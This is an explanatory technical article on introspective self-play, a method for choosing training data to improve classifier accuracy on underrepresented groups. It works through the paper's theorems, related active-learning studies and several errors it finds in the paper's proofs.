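# Introspective self-play: Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues on choosing training data for underrepresented groups

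## Why the mix of training data limits accuracy on small groups

Introspective self-play (ISP) is a method for training a classifier, a model that sorts examples into categories, when some kinds of example are scarce in the training data. Liu, Dvijotham and colleagues introduced it at ICLR 2023 in *Pushing the Accuracy-Group Robustness Frontier with Introspective Self-Play*. Besides its ordinary task, the model is trained to predict whether an example comes from an underrepresented group. This is meant to make the model's uncertainty a better guide to which new examples people should label next. If that works, the labelled data will include more examples from the scarce groups, and a model trained on that data can do better on those groups without doing worse overall.

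Jeremiah Zhe Liu is the first of seven authors, most of them at Google Research. Balaji Lakshminarayanan and Deepak Ramachandran are joint senior authors, and Martin Strobel, a student researcher from the National University of Singapore, joined after the paper was first submitted to ICLR. Lakshminarayanan mainly studies predictive uncertainty, including whether a model's confidence tracks its chance of being wrong. dblp's *Balaji Lakshminarayanan* lists, among other publications, the 2017 paper on deep ensembles (several separately trained networks whose disagreement measures uncertainty) and a 2019 study of how reliable such measures remain when the data shift. Google Research's staff profile, *Balaji Lakshminarayanan*, lists Google Brain as the employer and DeepMind as an earlier one.

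Liu, Dvijotham and colleagues had already presented the method at a NeurIPS 2022 workshop on distribution shifts, in *Pushing the Accuracy-Fairness Tradeoff Frontier with Introspective Self-play*. The ICLR title replaces "fairness" with "group robustness", although the later paper's theory section still uses the term "fairness risk". The newer wording is more exact because the paper measures accuracy on whichever group fares worst, which matches one idea of fairness, the max-min idea associated with the philosopher John Rawls. A model can improve on that measure and still treat groups very unequally, and raising accuracy on the best-served group widens the gap without changing the score.

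### Average accuracy and the worst group

Suppose a tenth of the population belongs to a small group and the rest to a large one. A classifier that is right for 95% of the large group and 60% of the small group has an average accuracy of 91.5%. Its worst-group accuracy is 60%, which can't be worked out from the average alone.

Ordinary training tends to produce results of this kind. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) picks the model with the lowest average loss over the training examples, where loss measures how wrong a prediction is. A group that supplies a tenth of the examples gets only a tenth of the weight in that average. An engineer can correct for this by multiplying the loss on the small group's examples, but this adds no information. If the training set holds forty examples of a group, the model has only those forty to learn from, whatever their weight, and a large weight makes the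 outcome depend heavily on their chance peculiarities.

In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) compared reweighting with changing the mix of training data. On five datasets, they kept the size of the training set fixed and varied only the shares of two groups, with and without reweighting. Reweighting helped most when one group had very few examples, but even then it helped less than a well-chosen mix would have. It had little effect on online-course and census data, and it made results worse on book reviews.

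Average and worst-group accuracy can pull against each other, and Liu and colleagues treat them as a pair to trade off. For a fixed training set D they look for the model f that minimises

R_acc(f | D) + λ R_robust(f | D)

where R_acc is the average risk (the expected loss over the population), R_robust is the risk on the worst group, and λ is a positive number that sets how much the worst group counts. Each λ picks out one model. The average and worst-group accuracies of these models trace a curve, the accuracy-group robustness frontier: no other model trained on the same data beats a point on it in both respects. Changing λ only moves along the curve. To move the curve itself, the paper proposes to leave the learning algorithm alone and change the data.

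### Labelling what the model is unsure about

Collecting more examples from the small groups is often hard because nobody can tell beforehand who belongs to them. In the paper's census task, the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the tail groups, meaning those with few examples, include women who earn more than that. The census form shows which people are women, but their income is the label still missing. The other task is to spot toxic online comments, and its groups also combine an identity, such as Muslim or LGBTQ, with a label, toxic or not.

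Active learning offers a way round this. A model trains on a small labelled set, then scores every example in a large unlabelled pool, for instance by how uncertain its prediction is. Annotators label the highest-scoring examples and add them to the labelled set, and the cycle repeats. A model trained on few examples of high-earning women should make uncertain predictions about them, so labelling the most uncertain examples should bring in more of them, even if the pool's examples aren't marked by group.

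Liu and colleagues explicitly require uncertainty to rise and fall with generalisation error, the error on examples outside the training set. Frédéric Branchaud-Charron and colleagues had already reported in 2021 that selecting data by uncertainty helped meet fairness goals on a synthetic image problem, while many other sampling methods for imbalanced data need to know the group of every example in the pool. On skewed data, however, the uncertainty of neural networks often does not track generalisation error, and ISP is an attempt to fix this.

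### The best share for each group

How many examples of each group should the training set hold? To answer this, Liu and colleagues adapt a risk model from Rolf and colleagues. They assume that the expected risk on group g is

c_g (α_g n)^(−p) + τ n^(−q) + δ

Here n is the number of training examples and α_g is the share of them from group g, so α_g n is the number of examples from that group. The constant c_g represents the group's difficulty, with a larger c_g meaning that more risk remains at any given count. The exponent p sets how fast that risk falls as the group's examples increase. The middle term, with size τ and exponent q, represents what the model gains from data of every kind, and δ is the risk that no amount of data removes.

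The quantity to minimise is ω times the average risk plus (1 − ω) times the worst group's risk, with ω between 0 and 1. This is the earlier trade-off rescaled, with ω = 1/(1 + λ). Theorem 1 gives the best shares:

α_g ∝ (γ_g c_g θ_g)^(1/(p+1))

The sign ∝ means that the shares are proportional to the right-hand side and scaled to add up to one. The term γ_g is the group's prevalence (its share of the population), and θ_g is an up-sampling factor.

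The formula follows from diminishing returns. At the best mix, replacing an example from one group with an example from another can't lower the objective, so the last example from each group must lower it by the same amount. That amount is proportional to γ_g c_g θ_g divided by α_g^(p+1), and solving for α_g gives the theorem. The factor θ_g equals ω for a group whose risk is below the highest. If ω is below 1, θ_g is greater than ω for a group that has or shares the highest risk, because an example from that group lowers the worst-group term as well as the average.

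The theorem ranks groups by γ_g c_g^(−1/p), which is prevalence discounted for difficulty, and raises θ from the bottom of the ranking up. A group can rank low because it is rare, hard to learn, or both. Raising the quantity to the power −p gives c_g γ_g^(−p), which is, up to a factor common to all groups, the group's risk when the training set mirrors the population. The lowest-ranked groups are therefore those with the highest risk under natural sampling. Suppose two groups are the same size, one is four times as hard to learn as the other, and p = 1. Natural sampling gives each group half the data. The harder group should get two thirds of the data to minimize average risk, or four fifths to minimize the worst group's risk.

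Now suppose the groups are equally hard and differ only in size, making up 90% and 10% of the population, again with p = 1. The table gives each group's risk in units of c/n, leaving out the terms common to both.

| Training mix | Small group's share | Small group's risk | Large group's risk | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as population | 10% | 10.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Best for ω = 1 (only the average counts) | 25% | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
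| Best for ω = 0.8 | 38% | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Best for ω = 0.5 | 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

At ω = 1 both factors θ are 1, so the ratio of the small group's share to the large group's is the square root of 0.1 to the square root of 0.9, or one to three. At ω = 0.8 the small group is the worst off, so the worst-group term applies only to it. Its θ is 0.8 + 0.2/0.1 = 2.8, against 0.8 for the large group. Multiplying by prevalence gives 0.28 and 0.72, and the square roots of these give the small group a share of about 38%. At ω = 0.5 the same calculation would give the small group slightly more than half, but the large group would then be the worst off. The optimum is therefore the point where the two groups do equally well, and this holds for every ω below 5/9.

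As the small group's share of the training data rises from 10% to 25%, average risk and worst-group risk both fall. Past 25%, the small group continues to improve, but average risk starts to rise. At an even split, average risk is the same as under the population mix, while worst-group risk is a fifth as high. Rolf and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their experiments, where population loss stayed nearly flat over the middle range of mixes while the losses of single groups could change considerably. Past an even split, both average and worst-group risk rise, so a sampling method can add too many tail-group examples.

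The result in the ω = 1 row predates ISP. Rolf and colleagues proved the theorem without the worst-group term and concluded that, among equally difficult groups, a small one should get at least its population share of the training data even if only average risk matters. How much more it should get depends on p. The 25% in the table falls to 19% with p = 0.5 and to 14% with p = 0.2. The even split at ω = 0.5 holds for any p. The case for heavy up-sampling therefore depends much more on concern for the worst group than on lowering average risk.

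These figures come from the proof in the paper's Appendix I. Appendix C.2 gives formulas for two groups of equal size, but they do not follow from the proof. For two identical groups with p = 1 and ω = 0.5, the formulas assign about 37% of the data to one group and 63% to the other, although symmetry requires half each. The paper formally defines a group as "underrepresented" if its θ exceeds ω. In the last row of the table, this oddly includes the group with 90% of the population, whose θ is about 0.56.

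### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem assumes the form of its risk curves, including a single exponent p for all groups, and the evidence for that form is mixed. When Rolf and colleagues let the exponents differ, the two groups' exponents were close in one image dataset (0.47 and 0.54) and far apart elsewhere. On the Adult census data, which ISP also uses, they estimated 0.018 for women and 0.21 for men. At those values, doubling the number of women would cut their group-specific risk term by about 1%, while doubling the number of men would cut theirs by about 14%. These estimates don't support a common p for the census task, but they are only a rough guide. Rolf and colleagues warn that quite different parameters can fit the same data. They also used random forests where ISP uses neural networks, and their groups were all women and all men, not high earners.

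Liu and colleagues also replace Rolf and colleagues' group-specific irreducible risk δ_g with a single δ in Theorem 1. This makes no difference for average risk, because a constant does not affect the best training shares. It can matter a great deal for the worst group, which may be worst off because its labels are noisy or its cases ambiguous. More examples from that group would then hardly help.

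Some groups seem to gain little from extra data. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned image and text models on training sets of fixed size, varying one subgroup's share from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Their data included Civil Comments, the source of ISP's toxicity task. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if fine-tuning had left that source out, but a chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not fine-tuning had included them. Some of the subgroups with the poorest initial results barely improved as their share grew, and rarity in the earlier training data did not reliably predict which subgroups would benefit. Alloula and colleagues also fitted power-law curves of the kind Theorem 1 assumes, but the fits were unstable. Their models had already trained on a random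 sample of the same data before fine-tuning, which probably softens the effect of leaving a group out. The result therefore does not carry over directly to a model trained from scratch, but it is evidence against assuming that any scarce group will benefit from extra data.

The theorem also assumes that the model is trained with each group's loss weighted by the group's prevalence. This requires group labels on the training set and differs from the reweighting in the paper's experiments. In addition, the objective is defined to include the expected risk of whichever group turns out worst, but the proof uses the highest of the groups' expected risks. The latter can be smaller, because an unlucky sample can make any group the worst.

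Even if every assumption held, the theorem would describe the best mix of groups without showing that ISP comes close to it. ISP picks individual examples by a score, and the proof doesn't bound how far the resulting mix is from the optimal one. Computing the best shares would require c_g and p, and estimates of these can be unreliable. When Rolf and colleagues fitted curves to ten small pilot samples of book reviews and used them to estimate the best mix for a set of 40,000, the recommended share of one group ranged from almost nothing to 82%. The risk model also assumes that a group's examples are drawn at random from that group. Active learning instead picks the examples the model is uncertain about, so a training set with exactly the right counts could still have risks very different from those the formula predicts.

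## Teaching a model to recognise underrepresented examples

In ISP, one model chooses which examples people will label, and a separate final model trains on the labelled examples. The first model can choose well only if its uncertainty estimates are good. Liu and colleagues measure uncertainty with an ensemble of ten neural networks. They replace the last layer of each network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a variance with every prediction. Both the ensemble and the Gaussian process layer build on earlier work by Lakshminarayanan.

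### How the sampling model measures uncertainty

The ensemble follows the 2017 paper on deep ensembles, which Lakshminarayanan wrote with Alexander Pritzel and Charles Blundell. Its networks start from different random weights. After training, they usually agree on inputs that resemble the training data and disagree more on other inputs.

The Gaussian process layer comes from a paper on distance-aware uncertainty that Liu, Lakshminarayanan and others published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2023. A network converts each input x into a list of numbers h(x), its hidden representation or embedding, and an ordinary last layer takes a weighted sum of those numbers. A Gaussian process layer compares embeddings instead. The similarity of two inputs is

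k(x, x′) = exp(−‖h(x) − h(x′)‖²)

which is 1 when the embeddings coincide and close to 0 when they are far apart. With this kernel, the textbook formula for the variance at x is

v(x) = 1 − s(x)ᵀ M s(x)

where s(x) lists the similarities between x and the training examples, and the matrix M depends only on the training data. If x is far from every training example, all the similarities are near zero, almost nothing comes off the 1, and the variance is at its highest. Close to a dense cluster of training examples, the variance falls towards zero. Liu and colleagues print the formula without the 1 and the minus sign. Taken literally, their version gives zero variance to an input unlike anything in the training data, the reverse of what they describe, so this is probably a slip of notation.

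For each example in the pool, they average v(x) over the ten networks and call the result predictive variance. It can only reflect differences that remain in the embedding h. If two inputs have the same embedding, the kernel treats them as identical, and averaging over ten networks doesn't help when all ten have lost the same feature.

### Feature collapse

ERM trains a network only to predict labels correctly, so input features that don't help with this can disappear from the embedding. This is called feature collapse. The features that distinguish minority examples are often irrelevant to their labels. When those features are lost, the network places unfamiliar minority examples close to familiar majority ones and assigns them low variance, so active learning misses the examples it is meant to find.

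Liu and colleagues demonstrate this with 5,000 points in a plane, split into two classes that each have one large cluster and one tiny cluster of fewer than five points. They trained one ten-network ensemble by ERM and another by introspective training, which adds the task of predicting whether a point belongs to a tiny cluster. The two ensembles learned almost the same boundary between the classes, but the ERM ensemble's variance was low all along it, even where there was no training data. Its embedding had stretched distances across the boundary and compressed distances parallel to it, which made the tiny clusters hard to tell from the large ones. Introspective training kept the clusters distinct, and variance stayed higher in the regions without data. The problem was worse in single ERM networks than in the ERM ensemble, so ensembling gives some protection.

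This evidence consists of pictures of well-separated clusters. Liu and colleagues report no score for the demonstration and no count of the points that an active learner would have picked. The pictures show that collapse can happen and that the extra task can undo it in an easy case. The evidence is mixed on whether collapse spoils active learning on real data.

### Uncertainty sampling on biased data

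Even without a remedy like ISP, uncertainty sampling sometimes finds small groups very well. Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, tested it on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images, so a network can do well on them by ignoring the bird. Choosing the images a pretrained network was least confident about turned up far more mismatched images than random selection did. Trained on these choices, the network was 11 percentage points more accurate on a set with balanced backgrounds, and it needed a fifth as many labels to match random selection's final accuracy.

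Networks that started from random weights did no better with uncertainty sampling, or did worse. Tamkin and colleagues also found that a linear classifier could separate bird type and background much more easily in the pretrained embeddings. They suggest this only as a possible mechanism, but it fits the account of feature collapse, in which a network that already represents backgrounds may still detect an unusual one. If so, ISP would help most with networks that have no pretraining. The sampling model in Liu and colleagues' census task has none, while the one for toxic comments starts from a pretrained BERT language model.

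Several studies from 2026 also report gains. *Positive-First Most Ambiguous* compares selection methods on a version of the CIFAR100 image collection in which some classes are very rare. Choosing the most ambiguous images gave an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.857, against 0.381 for random selection. However, a tail group can also be part of a common class. Chew and Wang's *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* includes a test closer to ISP's problem. Confidence-based queries contained 35.8% minority examples on average, against 3.6% for random ones. On Dominoes, a benchmark that combines handwritten digits with photographs, minority-group accuracy reached 40.6%, compared with 25.4% for random selection.

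*Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) explains, for a simple linear classifier, why uncertainty sampling can find minority examples even if ERM doesn't detect what makes them different. The classifier relies partly on a feature that determines the label and partly on a spurious feature that accompanies the label in most of the data. For majority examples, both features push the prediction the same way, so the examples end up far from the decision boundary. For minority examples, the features push in opposite directions, so on average these examples lie closer to the boundary and the classifier is less certain about them. The proof only concerns averages, so individual minority examples can still lie far on the wrong side of the boundary, where the classifier is confident but wrong and uncertainty sampling will not select them.

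The experiments by Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues fit both parts of this argument. On ColoredMNIST, where a digit's colour is a misleading clue to its label, selecting by entropy (a measure of how evenly a prediction spreads over the classes) needed about 350 labels to reach 60% worst-group accuracy, which random selection never reached. Averaging uncertainty over whole sources of data and sampling from the most uncertain source needed only 67. On tissue images from five hospitals, entropy needed 370 labels to reach 90% accuracy on the worst hospital, while the source-based method needed 66. Random selection reached 70% with fewer labels than entropy but did not reach 80%. Tamkin and colleagues had found no benefit from uncertainty sampling on images from the same collection, using a different pretrained network.

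Silcock and Löwe (2026) report the clearest failure in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*. They trained text classifiers to find a class that made up about 1% of a collection, and deliberately left part of that class out of the first labelled set. With news articles, this did little harm. When the first set contained no sports articles, least-confidence sampling produced a classifier that found 90% of them, compared with 56% for random sampling. With hate speech against religious groups, the initial examples all targeted Muslims. The classifier trained with least-confidence sampling then caught 2% of the hate speech against other religions, compared with 17% for random sampling. It had apparently learned to classify the missing kinds as harmless with high confidence, so least-confidence sampling rarely selected them. The network was pretrained, so pretraining alone does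 not prevent the problem.

Two other results show that uncertainty can be high for reasons unrelated to the group of interest, and that the chosen examples may bring no benefit. In *Exploring Entropy-based Active Learning for Fair Brain Segmentation*, Danaee, Gaillochet and colleagues (2026) trained networks to outline one small structure in synthetic brain scans. When they averaged entropy over the whole scan, selection favoured the easier of two groups and gave the worst results of any method. When they used entropy from the region around the structure, selection favoured the harder group and beat random selection on a score that penalises unequal accuracy. Chew and Wang found that confidence-based queries did almost no better than random ones on Civil Comments, the source of ISP's toxicity data, with minority accuracy of 40.3% and 40.1% respectively. Under their own training method, which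 gives each new batch a separate role instead of mixing it into the old data, the figures were 58.0% and 49.2%. The small gain on that dataset may therefore be partly due to how the final training uses the new examples.

None of these subgroup studies tests ISP, and it is unclear how well it would have done. Silcock and Löwe include two methods that, like ISP's predictive variance, look for examples unlike the labelled set in the network's embedding. One trains a second classifier to tell labelled from unlabelled documents, and it raised recall on the omitted hate speech to 55%. The other, Core-Set, picks the examples farthest from their nearest labelled neighbour, and it reached only 16%, no better than random selection. Measuring distance in an embedding is evidently not enough by itself, and the results also depend heavily on what the embedding contains.

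### A second output for group membership

Introspective training changes the embedding by giving the network something else to predict. Each labelled example has its ordinary task label y and an underrepresentation label b, which is 1 for a member of a tail group and 0 for anyone else. (ISP can estimate b when nobody has recorded the groups.) The network has a single embedding and two outputs, or heads:

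f_y(x) = β_y · h(x) + a_y

f_b(x) = β_b · h(x) + a_b

Each β is a list of weights and each a is a constant. A sigmoid function turns f_b(x) into a probability that x belongs to a tail group. Training minimises

L(y, f_y(x)) + L_b(b, f_b(x))

where L is the usual loss for the task and L_b is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the network gives the correct answer a low probability. Since both heads use the same embedding, the network can do well on the second term only if h retains features that distinguish the tail groups, including those that are useless for the first. The two terms have equal weight, so there is no new setting to tune, and with known groups the cost is about that of ERM. Only the labelled examples need a value of b. The model scores the pool without any group information.

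Much earlier fairness research did the opposite and trained embeddings to hide group membership. In ISP, the embedding that exposes group membership belongs to the sampling model. The final model is a separate network trained without the second head.

### How much Proposition 1 guarantees

Liu and colleagues write that ISP "provably improves" both the representation and the uncertainty estimates. The support for this is their Proposition 1, which has a short proof. It assumes that training has succeeded completely, so that the second head gives the true probability p(b=1 | x). The input to a sigmoid is the log-odds of its output, and Bayes' rule splits these log-odds in two:

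β_b · h(x) + a_b = log o(x) + log [p(b=1) / p(b=0)]

Here o(x) = p(x | b=1) / p(x | b=0), which compares how likely x is among tail-group examples with how likely it is among the rest. The last term is the same for every example. Subtracting the equation for one example from the equation for another therefore removes both constants:

β_b · (h(x₁) − h(x₂)) = log o(x₁) − log o(x₂)

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the product on the left can't exceed the length of β_b times the length of h(x₁) − h(x₂). Hence

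‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≥ |log o(x₁) − log o(x₂)| / ‖β_b‖

The proof is sound, so two examples with different chances of belonging to a tail group can't have the same embedding. But the lower bound on the distance between their embeddings shrinks as the weight norm ‖β_b‖ grows.

Two examples with tail-group probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01 have log-odds of 2.20 and −4.60, a difference of 6.79. The table gives the minimum distance that the proposition guarantees between them and the greatest similarity that the kernel can assign at that distance. The last column gives the variance at the first example, which is roughly 1 minus the square of the similarity if many labelled majority examples share the second example's embedding and no other training data lie nearby.

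| Weight norm ‖β_b‖ | Guaranteed distance | Greatest similarity | Lowest variance (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.40 | 0.00001 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.36 | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.21 |

The example that probably belongs to the tail group is certain to stand out from the majority cluster if the norm is 2, but with a norm of 20 it may be nearly indistinguishable from that cluster and have only a fifth of the maximum variance, even though the second head identifies it correctly. These are worst cases, and the real distances could be much larger.

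Nothing in the training loss keeps the norm small. Dividing every embedding by ten and multiplying the weights of both heads by ten leaves all the predictions and both losses unchanged, but divides every distance by ten. A Gaussian process output layer, which the experiments use, would make the predictions sensitive to the scale of the embedding, but the proposition assumes linear heads. The 2023 paper on distance-aware uncertainty also constrained the weights of the hidden layers so that the embedding would roughly preserve distances between inputs. Liu and colleagues don't list that constraint among the settings of their ISP models.

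The proposition sets a lower bound on the distance between two examples, but it doesn't compare that distance with the one ERM would produce, and on some data ERM might keep them further apart. It also doesn't cover variance or prediction error. The distance is linked to variance through the kernel, but it has no such link to margin, the gap between the two class probabilities, which Liu and colleagues use to select toxic comments. "Provably" is fair for the claim that the embedding must carry some information about b, but only experiments can establish that this improves the uncertainty estimates.

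The protection also covers only the distinction between underrepresented examples and the rest. The label b combines all the tail groups, so the proposition doesn't require the embedding to separate toxic comments about Muslims from toxic comments about LGBTQ people. A scarce group that isn't marked as underrepresented gets no protection unless it resembles a marked group.

Liu and colleagues also note in Appendix C.1 that the second head can learn the true probabilities only if there are enough training examples near x, and that a group with extremely few examples may be impossible to tell from labelling errors. The number needed depends on how much the groups overlap. In the two-dimensional demonstration, two examples per tiny cluster were enough because the clusters were well separated. A tail group that closely resembles the majority, or lies inside it, would need more.

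Errors in b also weaken the guarantee, because they pull the probabilities towards each other. If a random 10% of the underrepresentation labels were wrong, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01 would become 0.82 and 0.108. The difference in log-odds would drop from 6.79 to 3.63, and the guaranteed distance would fall by almost half at any given norm. This is a serious problem because the method often has to estimate these labels.

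## Estimating who is underrepresented without group labels

When nobody has recorded which training examples belong to tail groups, ISP has to estimate the underrepresentation label b before its second output head can learn from it. A common shortcut is to train an ordinary classifier and treat its mistakes as signs of a tail group. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, built a well-known method on this idea, usually called JTT. (Its first author is Evan Zheran Liu, not the Jeremiah Zhe Liu who led the work on ISP.)

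### Mistakes as a sign of a tail group

JTT first trains a model by ERM for a limited number of epochs, or passes through the data. The training examples this model misclassifies form an error set, and a second model then trains on data that repeats each of them many times. The method relies on networks learning common patterns first. On Waterbirds, a briefly trained network mostly uses the background, so it tends to misclassify waterbirds photographed on land.

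JTT raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 72.6% to 86.7%. Across four datasets, it closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO, which minimises the worst group's loss but needs a group label for every training example. Its average accuracy was 4.2 percentage points below the best method on each dataset.

The error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19.1% of it. The published group sizes and error rates imply that about half of the set was waterbirds on water, which have the usual background. They were probably misclassified because waterbirds are the rarer class. Including these waterbirds on water still helped, since removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy by six points. Replacing each member of the error set with a random example from the same group lowered it by only 0.7 points, so on this dataset JTT works mainly by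 changing the mix of groups. ISP's use of its labels is more demanding, because a network has to learn from them what distinguishes tail-group examples.

JTT also needs some group labels. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues chose its settings, including when to stop training the first model, by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds, and from 81.1% to 40.6% on the CelebA face photographs. The validation set could be small, though. On Waterbirds, 119 photographs were enough.

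### Noise, bias and variance

Liu and colleagues object that a model's error mixes the effect of scarce data with the effect of bad labels. They rely on a decomposition that Pedro Domingos published in 2000. For an example with label y, the expected loss over random training sets D is

E[L(y, f_D)] = E[L(y, ỹ)] + L(ỹ, f̄) + E[L(f̄, f_D)]

Here f_D is the prediction of a model trained on D, ỹ is the best possible prediction from the input, and f̄ is the central prediction of all such models (their average, if L is squared error). The first term is noise, which comes from wrong labels or ambiguous inputs. The second is bias, the distance between the central prediction and the best one. The third is variance, the scatter of individual models' predictions around the central prediction. Scarce data can increase bias and variance, but adding more data does not reduce noise.

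The paper's appendix works this out for ridge regression, which here estimates one number θ for each group and shrinks the estimates towards zero. With n examples, noise variance σ² and a penalty of strength κ, the expected squared error is

σ² + (κθ)²/(n + κ)² + σ²n/(n + κ)²

Let θ = 2 and κ = 10. A rare group with 10 examples and a noise variance of 1 has an expected error of 2.03, of which 1.03 is bias and variance. A common group with 1,000 examples and a noise variance of 4 has an expected error of 4.00, of which 0.004 is bias and variance. Ranking the groups by error would therefore assign the next labels to the common group, where they could reduce the expected error by at most about 0.004.

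A wrong label on an ordinary example has the same effect. The better the model has learned the common pattern, the more confidently it predicts a different label, and the larger the error. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) notes that Waterbirds, a standard test of group robustness, contains mislabelled examples. Liu and colleagues add that the error of a single model is an unstable estimate of variance, and that training error usually underestimates that variance.

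### Cross-validated self-play

Their alternative compares models that trained on an example with models that did not:

1. Divide the labelled data into ten splits.
2. Train ten networks by ERM, one on each split.
3. Let every network predict the label of every example. Each example then has "seen" predictions, from networks that trained on it, and "unseen" predictions, from the others.
4. Stop training early, when the error of the unseen predictions levels off.
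5. Average the distance between the seen prediction and each unseen prediction. This is the generalization gap, which serves as the estimate of b.

Although the method is called self-play, these ten networks train separately and never interact, unlike programs that learn chess or Go by playing against themselves.

With p for a predicted probability, the estimate is

b̂(x) = average over the unseen networks k of |p_seen(x) − p_k(x)|

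The seen prediction stands in for ỹ, the best possible prediction. If it is a good substitute, its distance from the unseen predictions reflects bias and variance but not noise.

Liu and colleagues call their loss mean squared error, but the formula they print is the absolute difference. The decomposition holds for squared error but not, in general, for absolute differences. Suppose an example's correct label is 1 and models predict 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 with equal probability. The average absolute error is 0.5, but the bias alone is 0.5, and the variance, also measured with absolute differences, adds 0.27. The decomposition therefore explains the idea behind the estimator but doesn't prove that the estimator isolates bias and variance.

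The table applies the absolute-difference formula to invented predictions. Every example has the recorded label 1.

| Example | Seen prediction | Unseen prediction | Error when seen | Error when unseen | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, correctly labelled | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Common, mislabelled | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Common, mislabelled, after longer training | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
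| Rare, correctly labelled, after too little training | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

In the first two rows, the gap correctly ranks the rare example above the mislabelled one, while training error would reverse the order. A network can learn the rare example by training on it but can't infer it from the rest of the data, so the gap is large. The mislabelled example has an error of 0.9 whether or not the network trained on it, so its gap is zero.

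The second row depends on early stopping. If a neural network trains for long enough, it can memorise a wrong label, and the mislabelled example then has a larger gap than the rare one. If training stops too soon, the network has not yet learned the rare example, so its gap almost vanishes. The method needs a period in training when networks have fitted the rare examples but not the wrong labels. There may be no such period for a mislabelled example in a sparse region, where few neighbours contradict the label.

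Liu and colleagues stop when a five-epoch running average of the unseen error first settles below 0.1, a threshold they chose from validation curves. The rule uses only unseen predictions, so it does not directly test whether the seen network has learned a rare example or memorised a wrong label.

### One seen prediction and nine unseen ones

The paper illustrates the procedure with five networks that each train on 60% of the data, so every example has three predictions from networks that trained on it (seen) and two from networks that didn't (unseen). In the experiments, each of ten networks trains on a single split, so every example has nine unseen predictions but only one seen. Using nine unseen predictions addresses the objection to relying on a single model's error, but the noise estimate still relies on one model. Any chance error in that model's prediction affects all nine comparisons,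 so averaging them doesn't remove it.

That one model is also weak. The census experiment starts with 2,500 labelled people, so each network trains on about 250. After eight rounds of active learning there are 14,500 labelled people, or 1,450 per network. Liu and colleagues point out that earlier methods also took their error signals from deliberately weak models. That is a fair reason to use weak models for the unseen predictions, which are supposed to show where a model fails, but not for the seen prediction, which should approximate the best possible prediction.

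Training ten networks on a tenth of the data each takes about as much compute as training one network on all of it, and the ten can run in parallel. If each network trained on half the data, an example would have about five predictions from networks that trained on it and five from networks that didn't, but training would take about five times as much compute.

The paper gives no precision or recall for the gap as a detector of tail groups, so it can't be compared with JTT's figures. Liu and colleagues argue that perfect detection is unnecessary, because labeling a hard majority example may be more useful than labeling an easy tail-group one. This fits their Theorem 1, in which a group's best share depends on its difficulty as well as its size. But it also changes the meaning of b, which then marks examples that are hard to predict, whatever their group.

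### A detection bound that exceeds one

Appendix H offers a guarantee. Theorem H.1 concerns a detector that flags an example if its loss ranks above a chosen quantile q of all losses. The losses are measured against the correct labels, so the theorem takes it for granted that noise is already gone. Let γ₀ be the majority's share of the data. For a random minority example with loss l₁, let F₀(l₁) be the fraction of majority losses below l₁. The theorem puts a lower bound on the probability that a flagged example belongs to the minority:

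P(minority | flagged) ≥ (1 − γ₀)² + γ₀ · (1 − γ₀)/(1 − q) · z²/(z² + 1)

where z is the mean of F₀(l₁) minus q, divided by the standard deviation of F₀(l₁).

Take a minority of 15%, set q = 0.9, and suppose that every minority loss exceeds every majority loss. F₀(l₁) is then always 1. Its standard deviation is zero, so z grows without limit and the last fraction tends to 1. The bound becomes

0.15² + 0.85 × 0.15/0.1 = 0.0225 + 1.275 = 1.2975

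A probability cannot be 1.30. The true value is 1, because every loss in the highest tenth comes from the minority.

The mistake is in the proof, in Appendix J.1. A minority example is flagged if its rank among all losses exceeds q, and that rank is a mixture:

F(l₁) = 0.85 F₀(l₁) + 0.15 F₁(l₁)

where F₁(l₁) is its rank among minority losses. The proof needs the probability that this sum exceeds 0.9. Instead, it applies the threshold to F₀ and F₁ separately and mixes the two probabilities, which is a different quantity. In the example, F₀(l₁) is 1 and F₁(l₁) is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The sum exceeds 0.9 when F₁(l₁) is above one third, which has probability 2/3. The proof's version gives 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.865. Bayes' rule then multiplies the result by 0.15/0.1 = 1.5, which turns 2/3 into the correct answer of 1 and 0.865 into 1.2975.

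The problem doesn't show up in the paper's own illustration, which uses the same minority share and q, a difference of 1 between the groups' mean losses, and standard deviations of 0.15. With these values, the formulas give about 0.92, which looks plausible. With standard deviations of 0.10, they give 1.19.

A weaker bound does hold. Since F(l₁) is at least γ₀F₀(l₁), the probability that a flagged example belongs to the minority is at least (1 − γ₀)/(1 − q) times the probability that F₀(l₁) exceeds q/γ₀. With q = 0.8 and fully separated losses, this gives 0.75, which is the exact probability because the detector flags 20% of the data, including the whole 15% minority. But the bound is zero whenever q is at least γ₀, so it is uninformative in the paper's example. The gap may still detect tail groups well in practice, but Theorem H.1 is not evidence that it does.

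### Other ways to manage without group labels

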